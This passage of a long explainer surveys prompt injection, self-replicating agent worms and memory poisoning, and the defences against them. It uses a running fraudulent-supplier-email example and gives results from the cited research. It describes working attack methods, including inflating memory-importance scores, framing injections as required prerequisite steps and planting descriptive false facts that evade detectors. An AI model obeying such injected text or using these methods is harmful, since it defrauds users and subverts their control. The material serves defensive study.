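A self-replicating prompt must enter each new agent's context to spread. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, each with its own memory. Before speaking, an agent loaded three memories, chosen by relevance, age and a model-assigned importance score from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the malicious prompt an average importance of 1.94, and the infection disappeared after three turns because other memories displaced the prompt. When the attackers added a request for the highest score, GPT-4o gave the prompt 10 every time. In a town of ten, it then reached every agent in an average of 4.7 turns.

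Copies of an attack also become less effective when a model has to restate them. In the AgentWorm study, an attack that spread by recommending a malicious skill succeeded at 96% of steps in a chain, and one that spread through a link succeeded at 86%. When agents had to write out the attack themselves, success fell to 74%. Its claims of authority weakened, so an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports the same decay when assistants carry the full prompt in memory without the attacker's web service. It also cites a study of poisoned skill files in which the attack spread through social posts but never got past the first new agent. An attack that sends a short pointer to an unchanging file is much less prone to this decay than one that depends on accurate copying, but it fails if the agent can't reach the file.

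Even perfect copies die out if infected agents meet too few others. Let R be the average number of new agents that each one infects before somebody cleans it. If c is the number of clean agents it contacts in that time and s is the chance of infecting each, then

R = c × s.

An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. At the overall success rates from the AgentWorm trials, two contacts before clean-up give an R of 0.8 for Kimi-K2.5 and about 1.7 for Minimax-M2.5. The attack could therefore die out among agents running Kimi-K2.5 but spread through the same network if they ran Minimax-M2.5. A third contact before clean-up would raise R for Kimi-K2.5 to 1.2.

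Zhang and colleagues projected that about 95% of 40,000 OpenClaw agents would remain infected even with Kimi-K2.5. They took the success rates from their trials, but assumed that in each cycle every agent had five contacts and people cleaned 5% of infected agents. Real agents may talk mostly within small groups, where an infected agent soon runs out of new agents to infect.

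## Keeping commands apart from the text an agent reads

Quick clean-up can stop an outbreak, but it isn't needed if the agent never obeys the first malicious email. Developers try to keep agents from obeying malicious text by training models to give outside text less weight, filtering that text before the model reads it, and building the surrounding software so that outside text can't determine the agent's actions.

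For example, a stranger posing as a user's paper supplier might send an email about delivery dates. The email gives a new bank account number, which belongs to the stranger, and asks the user's assistant to remember it for future payments. The user then asks the assistant to summarise the day's email. The stranger's email contains both a command to save the number and a false claim about whose account it is, and most defences target the command.

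### Training a model to rank its sources

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow a ranking of sources like the one in OpenAI's Model Spec, with tool results at the bottom. A model should still follow some lower-ranking instructions, such as a user's request that a car dealer's chatbot speak Spanish. The researchers therefore separated lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher ones from those that conflict with them or are unrelated.

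To teach GPT-3.5 to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit with higher-ranked ones, the researchers had a language model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. They placed the parts at different ranks and trained GPT-3.5 to answer as if the whole request had come from the top rank. When lower-ranked instructions conflicted with higher-ranked ones, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never read the lower-ranked ones. To produce hard cases for web browsing, they trained a second model to write injections that confused the first, and inserted these into search results. They then trained the first model to give the original answer to the clean results.

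The paper reports a 63% improvement in resisting attempts to extract the developer's instructions. Resistance to jailbreaks, which the training data did not include, improved by more than 30%. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore, so an assistant trained this way should summarise the supplier's email and save nothing. Their two kinds of training data imply different summaries, however. In the browsing data, the target answer leaves out the injected text. In the data for narrow text-processing tasks, the target answer treats an injected instruction as part of the text, so a model asked for the main verbs in a passage should include the instruction's verbs. By that standard, a correct summary of the email would report the new account number.

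Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, found a way to make training data without anyone writing attacks or judging answers:

1. They take an example from a public collection of instructions. It might ask for a Python function, supply data describing what the function should do, and include a good answer.
2. They pick a second example at random, such as a question about whether dinosaurs exist, with its answer.
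3. They add the second instruction to the end of the first example's data.
4. They record the Python function as the good answer and the reply about dinosaurs as the bad one.

In 10% of cases, they also insert a finished reply before the second instruction, so that the first task looks complete.

An earlier method by some of the same researchers, StruQ, trains on similar inputs but uses only the good answer. For an input x and good answer g, it minimises −log p(g|x), which makes g more likely. This has little effect on the bad answer b, because a language model can produce an enormous number of other texts, and making one more likely need not make a particular other one much less likely. SecAlign uses Direct Preference Optimization, the method that learns from pairs of answers, and minimises

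−log σ(β(r(g) − r(b))), where r(y) = log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

As in the formula for learning from ratings, π is the model in training and π₀ is a copy saved before training. At the start, both values of r are zero and the result is about 0.69. Suppose training lowers the log probability of the bad answer by 20 and leaves that of the good answer unchanged. With β at 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, the result falls to −log σ(2), or about 0.13. The result of StruQ's formula would not change, because that formula doesn't contain the bad answer.

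The researchers attacked the trained models with three automated methods that used the models' weights to optimise the attack text. The table gives the highest success rate among the three.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign did not lower either model's score on a test of general usefulness. The standard test injection was an order to print a certain word, which had nothing to do with the user's request. An injected request to update a supplier's bank details fits an email assistant's job much better, so a model may be less likely to reject it.

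Later work extended both methods. Chen and colleagues used an improved SecAlign to build an open model with 70 billion parameters. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level hierarchy and a training formula that penalises severe violations more heavily. However, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times.

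Ranking instructions by role also makes the role tag more useful to an attacker. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that once software gives text a privileged tag, the model's training increases that text's influence. In the Bedrock demonstration, the attacker's instructions were loaded from memory into the system instructions, so a model that had learned the hierarchy perfectly would have been more likely to obey them.

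### Filters for injected commands

A filter is usually a small classifier that reads incoming text and blocks anything resembling a known injection. Developers can add one without retraining the main model, and it stops crude attacks. It is less reliable on text that could be innocent. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a hotel application whose search results include a remark that the user prefers Osaka for all future queries. No fixed rule can reject that remark without also rejecting ordinary explanations, and a filter that judges meaning has to be another language model with similar weaknesses.

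The supplier's email poses the same problem. Real suppliers change banks and ask customers to update their records. The filter would need to check who owns the account, and it can't do that from the wording.

False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a filter catches 90% of injections but also flags 1% of harmless emails. It would flag about 110 harmless emails for every malicious one it caught. A user who has dismissed a hundred false alarms is unlikely to examine the next alert carefully.

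Another kind of detector, MELON, checks the agent's actions instead of the wording of the text. It runs the agent once with the user's request and again with a neutral request to summarise the same material. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the material rather than the user's request. MELON would flag the supplier's email if it made the agent save a number in both runs, but would have no tool call to compare if the email only put a false number into the summary.

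### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most researchers had tested these defences on fixed collections of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of the defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

In the search attack, a language model proposes several versions of an injection, the researchers test them against the defended system, and the model rewrites the most promising ones. Another attack trains the attacking model with reinforcement learning, which changes its weights as it learns what works. The table shows the results for the main defences against prompt injection.

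| Defence | Method | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Spotlighting | marks which text to trust | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | repeats the user's request after outside text | above 95% |
| StruQ | training | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | filter | above 90% |
| PIGuard | filter | 71% |
| MELON | compares two runs | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the method |

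Meta SecAlign, the improved 70-billion-parameter version, had let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks on the same benchmark. The researchers tested different defences in different ways, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show that a low success rate for old attacks is poor evidence of how well a defence will stop new ones.

Many successful injections disguised their attempt to override the user. One presented deleting a file as something company policy required whenever somebody moved a meeting. Others described the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. An attacker could likewise write in the supplier's email that the assistant must record the new account before it can process any delivery notice. Against MELON, the search found injections that instructed the agent to ignore them if its task was only to summarise.

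The test conditions favored the attackers. According to *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025), the reinforcement-learning attack used 32 sessions of five rounds each, and in the tests on filters the attacker received the filter's confidence score. A stranger could open an account with the same product, test the attack there, and send the user only the version that worked. This would avoid sending one user 160 strange emails, which would soon attract attention. The tests would be less reliable if the user's inbox or settings changed how the assistant responded.

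Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every case. The human result pools all participants' attempts, so it doesn't show how often a typical participant succeeded.

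### Recent rates and the number of attempts

Developers now publish some injection results in system cards, the testing and risk reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat summarised the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) reported figures from the June card for Claude Fable 5.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
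| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

The same model blocked every attack in one setting and failed in most cases in another, so a single figure for a model's resistance means little. The number of attempts also matters, since the attack success rate rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% with 200. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Some cases must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, and in about a fifth of them the attacks still failed after 200 attempts.

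Fable 5's rate was about a fifth of Opus 4.8's, which suggests that resistance is improving. How much protection the 0.41% figure represents depends on whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If it is a share of attempts, an attacker would have a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 independent tries. Protection would be far stronger if it is a share of scenarios, because almost all of them would have withstood 200 tries.

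Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In October 2026, OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol at 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The second score applies to the supplier's email, but we can't tell from it alone how many attempts an attacker had. If each email had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would need 24 emails for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

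The security vendor PromptArmor says the attacks in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks, have succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that result, but it is consistent with the system cards, since the rates above for indirect attacks are all greater than zero except in the restricted coding test.

Even a low success rate per attempt can be too high when an attack plants a lasting lesson. The stranger needs the assistant to save the false number only once, and later failed attempts don't remove it.

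### Fixing the plan before reading the email

Developers can also assume that outside text will sometimes fool a model, and build the software so that a fooled model can do little. In 2023, Willison proposed using two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and controls the tools, while a quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found a flaw in this design. If the user asks the assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes, the quarantined model has to find the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead.

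Their system, CaMeL, adds a program and a set of labels. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the parts fit together. For the supplier's email, it would work as follows:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request for a summary and writes a short program. The program fetches today's email, asks the quarantined model to summarise it, and displays the result. The privileged model never reads the email.
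2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and labels them with their source and with who may read them.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns a summary. If it obeys the request to save the account number, nothing happens, because it has no tools and the program contains no step that saves anything.
4. The interpreter gives the summary the same labels as the email, because it derived one from the other.
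5. The user reads the summary.

This design treats outside text as data, as the grammar-based parser in the calendar example does. A language model still writes the program, but only before it can read anything the stranger wrote.

The labels matter when the user later asks the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice using the details in the latest email. The new program must take an account number from the message and pass it to the payment tool. The interpreter has tracked where the number came from, so a security policy can require the user's approval for any account that isn't on a trusted list. Without such a policy, the program would run as planned and pay the stranger.

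The protection also depends on what the user asks for. If the user asks the agent to summarise the email and remember anything important, saving becomes a legitimate step in the program. The stranger's number can then enter memory unless another policy blocks it.

### What the fixed plan costs

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, say that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks with tools such as email. They attribute many of the failures to CaMeL treating all outside data as equally risky, and suggest lighter checks for actions such as reading a calendar and stricter ones for payments. The paper doesn't test whether this would raise the completion rate.

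An agent can't fully plan some tasks in advance. When an employee tells an assistant to make the changes Alice requests in her email, the assistant has to read the email to learn the steps. An agent that operates a computer through its screen has a similar problem, because it normally looks at the screen before choosing each click.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write a plan for a computer-use agent, with branches for everything the agent might meet, including pop-ups and failed clicks. The plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and about five calls on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models working without the restriction, and some smaller models improved by up to 19%.

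Foerster and colleagues point out that the plan protects the order of actions but not the data those actions use. Their attackers exploited that data by placing a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already had a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and reached the attacker's site without departing from the plan. The supplier's false account number works the same way, because it puts a bad value into a step the user asked for.

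Mathematical proofs can establish exactly what some restrictions achieve. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with an imaginary copy that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys outside text. The agent is secure if an injection can make it reveal only what the copy could also have revealed about the user's data. By this definition, an assistant whose job is to send its owner's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting may do so, but it may not add a password reset code.

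The central theorem covers agents that permanently lose every tool an injection could misuse when they first read outside text. It holds for any plan and any injected text, provided that each injection triggers one tool call and the model doesn't use the secret data to decide when to obey. The timing is essential because if the agent reads an email and gives up its sending tool a few steps later, an injection can trigger the tool in between.

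The computer-checked proofs also show that security can make an agent less useful. An agent that can't send anything after reading an email can't reply to it. In one version of a CaMeL-like design, the agent was secure only because the software refused every reply, including legitimate ones. Dongol notes that software that blocked all actions would also pass the security test, so developers must measure usefulness separately.

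### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule for agents without a fixed plan. Within one session, an agent that works without human supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes text from untrusted sources.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

The assistant in the example reads a stranger's email and has access to a private inbox, so under the rule it should not save the account number or make a payment without approval. It could also accept email only from known senders, or work in an isolated environment with no private data.

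In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison called the rule the best practical advice available, but objected that an agent without access to private data can still do harm if it reads untrusted text and can change things. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that the rule's second property covers any system that matters to the user, not just private data. Meta also relabeled agents with only two of the properties from "safe" to "lower risk" in its diagram.

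Checking each session separately can miss attacks that pass through an agent's memory. Suppose the assistant saves the stranger's number on Monday, perhaps because its designer didn't count saving a note as a change. On Friday, it pays an invoice in a new session without reading any email. It appears to have only private data and the power to pay, but the number in its memory came from a stranger.

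Dongol found the same weakness in a model of the 2024 attack on ChatGPT's memory. The restrictions treated a web page as untrusted but trusted the saved memory, so each new session gave the planted instruction a chance to leak the user's messages. Treating the memory as untrusted too stopped the leak, but it also removed the relevant tools whenever the agent loaded the memory.

Dongol shows that if a user approves a sending tool for one message, an injected command can use that approval to send something else. Approving the exact message prevents this. For a payment, the user would need to approve the amount and the account number, and would still have to notice if the number was wrong. Users are less likely to notice when requests are frequent, because they start to approve them automatically.

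### Can training remove the flaw?

Researchers disagree about how well training can protect models against prompt injection. Chen and colleagues took SecAlign's results as a sign that secure models may be possible. The fall in attack success rates from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is consistent with steady progress. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, has said the long-term goal is an agent that users can trust as they would a competent, security-aware colleague, but in October 2025 he still called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem".

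Willison doubts that reliable defences of this kind will arrive soon and prefers to limit what a fooled agent can do. The NCSC also treats prompt injection as a risk that no product can remove. Nasr and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They note that training made image classifiers more robust only when researchers generated fresh attacks against the model throughout training. Chen and colleagues avoided this for SecAlign because it would have taken too much computing time.

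CaMeL and Dongol's proofs support a third position, that design can eliminate certain failures. The guarantee covers only the failures the designer has defined, and the agent has to give up some tasks. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers who explicitly recommend accepting this limit and building agents that can't perform arbitrary tasks.

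The evidence favours containment for actions that a user can't easily reverse. For a bank transfer, a rule that new accounts need approval is more dependable than any published success rate, because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the email is. Training is still necessary where no such rule exists, including in CaMeL's quarantined model, which must read the stranger's text and produce an accurate answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, divides the work similarly in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). It says model developers have more to do against prompt injection and memory poisoning, and companies using the models can already restrict permissions, isolate agents and keep logs.

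### A false number in the summary

None of these restrictions stops the supplier's email from misleading the user directly. CaMeL can run its program correctly and still display a summary with the new account number. If the user then logs in to the bank's own website and pays the stranger, the assistant has taken no forbidden action. Copilot's false bank details reached users this way, in an answer to a question.

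The designers and critics of these systems acknowledge the gap. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL checks what goes into tools but not what the agent tells the user. Meta says its rule doesn't address misinformation in an agent's response. Dongol's proofs cover leaks of the user's data but exclude injections that cause harm without leaking anything.

Tallam and Miller propose a second check that scans each response for commands, suspicious links and contradictions with the task. This might catch a summary that repeats the request to save the number. It would find little to flag in a summary that mentioned only the supplier's change of bank, which is normal for a supplier.

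The labels that CaMeL already keeps could be more useful if the software displayed them. The summary could show the old account number beside the new one, with a note that the new one came in an email from an address the user has never dealt with. The assistant would then be presenting the new number as a stranger's claim, and the user would have a reason to call the supplier. If the software dropped the label when it saved the summary, the next session would have only the false number.

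## Controlling what an agent stores and undoing the damage

The supplier's false account number does lasting harm only if the assistant saves it as a fact about the supplier. Even after the model misreads the email, the software around it can prevent this by enforcing write authority. Write authority here means rules on who may cause an entry to be saved and whom the entry applies to. Dash and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for whatever decides an entry's content. In three of their four write channels, the model's judgement largely decides the content.

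In an office, an employee could save a preference about how the assistant writes to them, which would apply only in their own sessions. The finance department could save a rule on expense claims that applied to everyone. A supplier could cause the assistant to record that an email from a certain address contained a new account number, but not that the number is correct.

### A false statement with no command in it

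A filter that checks each entry before the software saves it is easy to add. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes one that searches for phrases such as "ignore previous" and can pass unclear cases to a language model. Such a filter works only if harmful entries look different from harmless ones.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested GhostWriter, an attack that avoids such signs. The attacker picks a request the user is likely to make later, such as sending a proposal to a client, and rewrites a message until it closely resembles ordinary emails on that subject. The attacker then sends it as an email or calendar invitation to the user, whose assistant automatically processes and saves incoming messages. When the user makes the request, the assistant is likely to retrieve the saved message. The attacker can measure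 the resemblance with public emails and a public embedding model, without access to the user's assistant.

The researchers wrote 16 attacks, each in a directive and a descriptive version. In one example, the directive version orders the assistant to copy an outside address on all client correspondence. The descriptive version introduces the address's owner as a new colleague who handles records, and politely asks the reader to include her. The researchers tested five memory systems with four language models, after filling each memory with a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events.

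On average, the assistants saved about 98% of the attacks, and the saved entries changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. The two systems that sometimes failed to save an attack, Mem0 and ExpeL, rewrite messages before storing them and can lose the harmful part.

For comparison, the researchers tried a standard prompt injection from the AgentDojo benchmark. It almost always failed against three of the systems, succeeded 1% to 22% of the time against MemoryOS, and succeeded 92% of the time against ExpeL. ExpeL learns from records of how earlier tasks went, and the researchers think it obeyed because the injection sounded authoritative. GhostWriter succeeded least often against ExpeL, at 28% to 63% depending on the model, because ExpeL treated saved entries as past examples rather than established facts. The 92% probably measures how often ExpeL obeyed the injection when first reading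 it. The systems saved the standard injection about as often as GhostWriter's messages, but it affected at most 16.7% of later requests, partly because searches rarely retrieved it.

DataFilter, a model trained to find prompt injections, caught none of the GhostWriter messages. GPT-5.4-mini, when asked to look for injections, caught 85% of the directive versions but only 6% of the descriptive ones.

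Detectors can recognise a command by features such as an imperative verb, a claim of authority or an action unrelated to the user's task, but a false statement may have none of these, and its wording doesn't show that it is false. Most descriptive versions of GhostWriter probably gave detectors more to recognise than a bare false fact would, since the published example still includes a polite request.

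Closer inspection by a language model helps, but not enough. In *MemMorph* (2026), a model that audited memory entries reduced an attack's success rate by 23.7 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded on over half the tasks. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) had a model score entries from 0 to 100 for maliciousness and varied the score at which the software blocked them. The strictest setting stopped every attack, but it also blocked every legitimate action. Among the tested settings that allowed every legitimate action, the strictest let 25.9% of attacks succeed.

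### Asking the user before saving

The owner of a personal memory has the authority to approve new entries, so the agent could request approval before saving one. The weakest way to arrange this is to instruct the model to do it. When Huang and colleagues added such a reminder to OpenClaw in their calendar tests, the agent saved none of the rules in images and PDFs but still saved 66.7% of those in plain text. A model that has already mistaken a stranger's text for the user's has no reason to request approval. It is safer for the software to display the exact entry and save it only if the user approves.

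In MPBench, attacks that waited for the user to give an ordinary "yes" entered OpenClaw's memory far more often than immediate commands did. The "yes" answered an unrelated question, so a casual reply in a chat is poor evidence of consent. These results give some support to the common objection that users approve requests to store an entry without reading them, but they don't show how carefully people read a separate request that displays the entry.

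The number of requests is a bigger concern. If an assistant asked about each of the 32 messages in the simulated week, it would make about 1,600 requests in 50 working weeks. Even careful reading might not help, because the descriptive email about a new colleague looks like ordinary office news.

Asking users less often, and only when they can make a useful decision, would reduce both problems. Louck's system can ask when an agent is about to act on an outsider's information. Each approval covers one action with one recipient and amount, and changing any of these cancels it. A request to approve a payment to an account first mentioned in a stranger's email gives the user something specific to check. A user who approves every request would still lose the money. Louck's tests did not measure how people respond to these requests.

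### Labels that survive summarising

To determine when to ask, the software needs a record of where each entry came from. In *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), each entry's provenance record has four fields: the agent that created the entry, the connection it came through, the trust level the system assigned to that agent at the time, and a dated list of later changes. An operator can use these records to find everything one agent wrote.

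The source of an entry is easy to lose when a model rewrites it. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) examined coding agents that summarise their own long conversations. The summaries had no field for the source, so a note taken from a downloaded file looked the same as one from the user. An attacker could also put a forged user label in the file. The summary would then record the attacker's text as the user's instruction, and the software would return it to the model as a user message.

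*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) found that checking sources after a summary was too late because the summary had already dropped them. Keeping a readable label in the text wasn't enough either, since the model could read it and still act on the entry. The software, not the model, therefore has to check the label before carrying out an action. Checking at that point without reliable labels blocked attacks but also blocked harmless actions that the user had confirmed.

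CaMeL tracks labels during a single task. Louck's system, TMA-NM, keeps them for as long as the memory lasts:

1. When the software saves an entry, it records whether the content came from the user, a trusted tool, the agent or an outsider. It decides this from the channel the content came through and ignores what the text claims about itself.
2. Anything the agent derives from an outsider's text keeps the outsider's label. This includes the agent's own summaries and the output of a trusted tool that received the text.
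3. Before an important action, such as a payment, the software checks whether the deciding value, such as the account number, came from an outsider.
4. If it did, the action goes ahead only when two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact action.

Louck compared this defence with other kinds on eight models. In the direct attack, the harmful entry kept its original source. In the other attacks, the attacker hid the source by using a summary, a trusted tool or several planted entries that appeared to confirm one another.

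| Defence | Direct attack succeeded | Attack with hidden source succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the entry's content | 0% | 68% |
| Following recorded links between entries | 0% | 47% |
| Labels that last for one session | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. The benchmark counts the same actions that the system's rules forbid, which makes the result less surprising. Louck also built the competing defences as examples of their types, so the table doesn't measure the original products. The protection depends on correct labels at the start, and a compromised trusted tool would supply wrong ones. TMA-NM also lets an outsider's claims influence the agent's answers, as long as the answers show the source of those claims.

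Strict labels can make useful memories unusable. When Louck removed the rule that lets trusted sources confirm an outsider's information, attacks still failed, but task completion fell from 96% to 77%. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its system limited how far low-trust sources could change the agent's beliefs, which made the agent reject a true correction from a low-trust source and answer wrongly. A false claim that came through a trusted tool also got past the limit every time, until the system tracked the claim's original source as well.

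### Keeping facts apart from rules

A saved fact gives an agent information, while a saved rule tells it what to do. An agent could therefore accept facts from outsiders but refuse their rules. Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry, and its middle setting takes this approach. A language model scores how much an entry resembles an instruction, t, and how identifiable its origin is, o. An instruction has a t of 1, contact information 0.1 and a plain fact 0. A statement from the user has an o of 1, and an email from an untrusted sender 0.2. The software calculates

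vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

and rejects the entry if the result is 0.6 or more.

An untrusted sender's instruction scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the software rejects it. The supplier's false account number counts as a fact, so it scores 0 × 0.8 = 0, as it would from any sender. The only other test requires a usefulness score above 0.4. That score is 0.6 times the entry's expected future use plus 0.4 times its reliability, so an essential fact from a completely unreliable source scores 0.6 and passes.

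In the experiments, assistants using GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini still saved at least 70% of the descriptive attacks with this setting. Separating facts from rules helps against planted commands, but false facts were the most successful kind of planted entry in the tests by Xie and colleagues.

In AM-Sentry's strictest setting, a language model scores each entry on seven properties, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts other memories. Any entry that fails the behaviour check is rejected outright. For the rest, a second model checks whether an injection in the entry has influenced the first model's scores. With three of the four language models tested, an average of 15% of the attacks got into memory. With Llama 3.1 8B, 77% did, so the defence needs a capable model.

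### Separate stores for separate people

Keeping a separate store for each user enforces the second part of write authority by limiting whose sessions an entry can affect. A team that wants to share knowledge could add a shared store. The assistant would save new entries to the user's own store, and only someone with authority over a subject could move an entry on that subject to the shared one. The supplier's false number would then mislead the assistant in one employee's sessions instead of the whole team's, but the assistant could still send the company's money to the wrong account.

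Researchers have tested shared memory less than other parts of memory security. Dash and colleagues left shared stores out of their study, and Louck did not cover memory shared between agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists access control for shared memory as an open problem, in particular how finely to divide permissions.

### Checks when the agent recalls an entry

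Some entries become harmful only when the agent uses them. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 1,227 attacks of three kinds. A single-entry attack puts the whole lie in one entry. A split attack spreads it over several harmless-looking entries, for example that a company has two servers, that the new one is faster, and that the new one has a certain address. A dormant attack takes effect only when the agent does a particular task, such as the monthly financial report. The table shows how often the agent gave the response the attacker intended.

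| Defence | Single entry | Split | Dormant | All attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Consistency check when saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Preferring reliable sources when recalling | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Combined defence | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

The check at saving worked best on single entries, which contained the whole lie. The recall method worked best against split attacks, which often fail if the search misses one of the pieces. The combined defence, which used both methods and a filter for unusual entries, reduced accuracy on harmless tasks only slightly in these tests, from 94.4% to 93.8%.

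Another kind of recall check compares memories with one another. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that retrieves several related entries and has the model reason from each one separately. The system discards an entry if the reasoning based on it differs too much from the rest. It also stores the faulty reasoning as a lesson, which the agent consults before later actions.

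In tests on an agent that handles health records, A-MemGuard cut the attack's success rate at the retrieval stage from 100% to about 2% or less. The attack's success rate at the final task fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, so the retrieval figure overstates the protection. The effect on ordinary work varied. With GPT-4o-mini and one search method, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 71.3% on health records but rose from 63.0% to 76.7% on general questions.

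This comparison works only if most of the retrieved entries are genuine. In one test, retrieving eight entries instead of two cut final attack success from 42% to 4%. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), an attacker can defeat A-MemGuard by flooding the memory until forged entries form the majority. The comparison also needs more than one record. *MemForm* (2026) adapted A-MemGuard to another memory design and had to skip the comparison when only one record was available. Checking a supplier's account number raises a similar problem, because the memory may hold one old number and one new one, and a genuine change of bank would look the same as a forged entry.

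AM-Sentry can also screen entries at recall, dropping those that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information or contain rules from untrusted sources. Combined with the strictest check at saving, this screening reduced overall attack success to below 12% with three models and to 20% with Llama. With the A-Mem memory system, scores for how closely answers matched the correct ones (from 0 to 1) fell by only 0.01 to 0.04 for most models, but ExpeL lost more as the rules became stricter. Torres and colleagues chose the formulas' weights by intuition and did not test attackers who knew about the defence. Such attackers have broken many defences against prompt injection, so these results are probably optimistic.

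### Letting entries expire

An expiry date limits how long a missed entry can do harm. If, as before, an attack has a 50% chance of planting an entry and the entry has a 10% chance of causing harm in each session, expiry after five sessions would cut the 20-session risk from about 0.44 to 0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 0.20. True facts would expire too, so the user would have to supply them again. A summary also has to keep the expiry date of its oldest source, or each rewrite would postpone the planted text's expiry.

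*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes DREAM, a system that gradually reduces the influence of suspicious entries instead of using a fixed date. DREAM adds small random changes to the numbers that represent each entry in searches. Poisoned entries tend to be less stable under these changes, so DREAM lowers the weight of unstable entries over repeated rounds. It then multiplies each entry's similarity to a request by the entry's weight. An entry with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5 scores 0.45, so it ranks below a fully trusted entry with a similarity of 0.6.

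Liu and colleagues report that DREAM cut the success of attacks with planted triggers by over 95% and ran up to 2.13 times as fast as A-MemGuard. However, DREAM reduces an entry's weight more slowly if the entry has helped with past tasks. A false account number could therefore keep its weight for longer if payments to it went through without an error.

### Deleting an entry and everything made from it

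Suppose the assistant has saved the supplier's false number and the owner discovers it a week later. By then, the memory contains four related entries:

| Day | Entry | Made from |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | A: the paper supplier's new account number | the stranger's email |
| Tuesday | B: the supplier delivers on Thursdays | the user's message |
| Wednesday | C: a summary with the delivery day and the new number | A and B |
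| Friday | D: steps for paying the supplier, with the new number | C |

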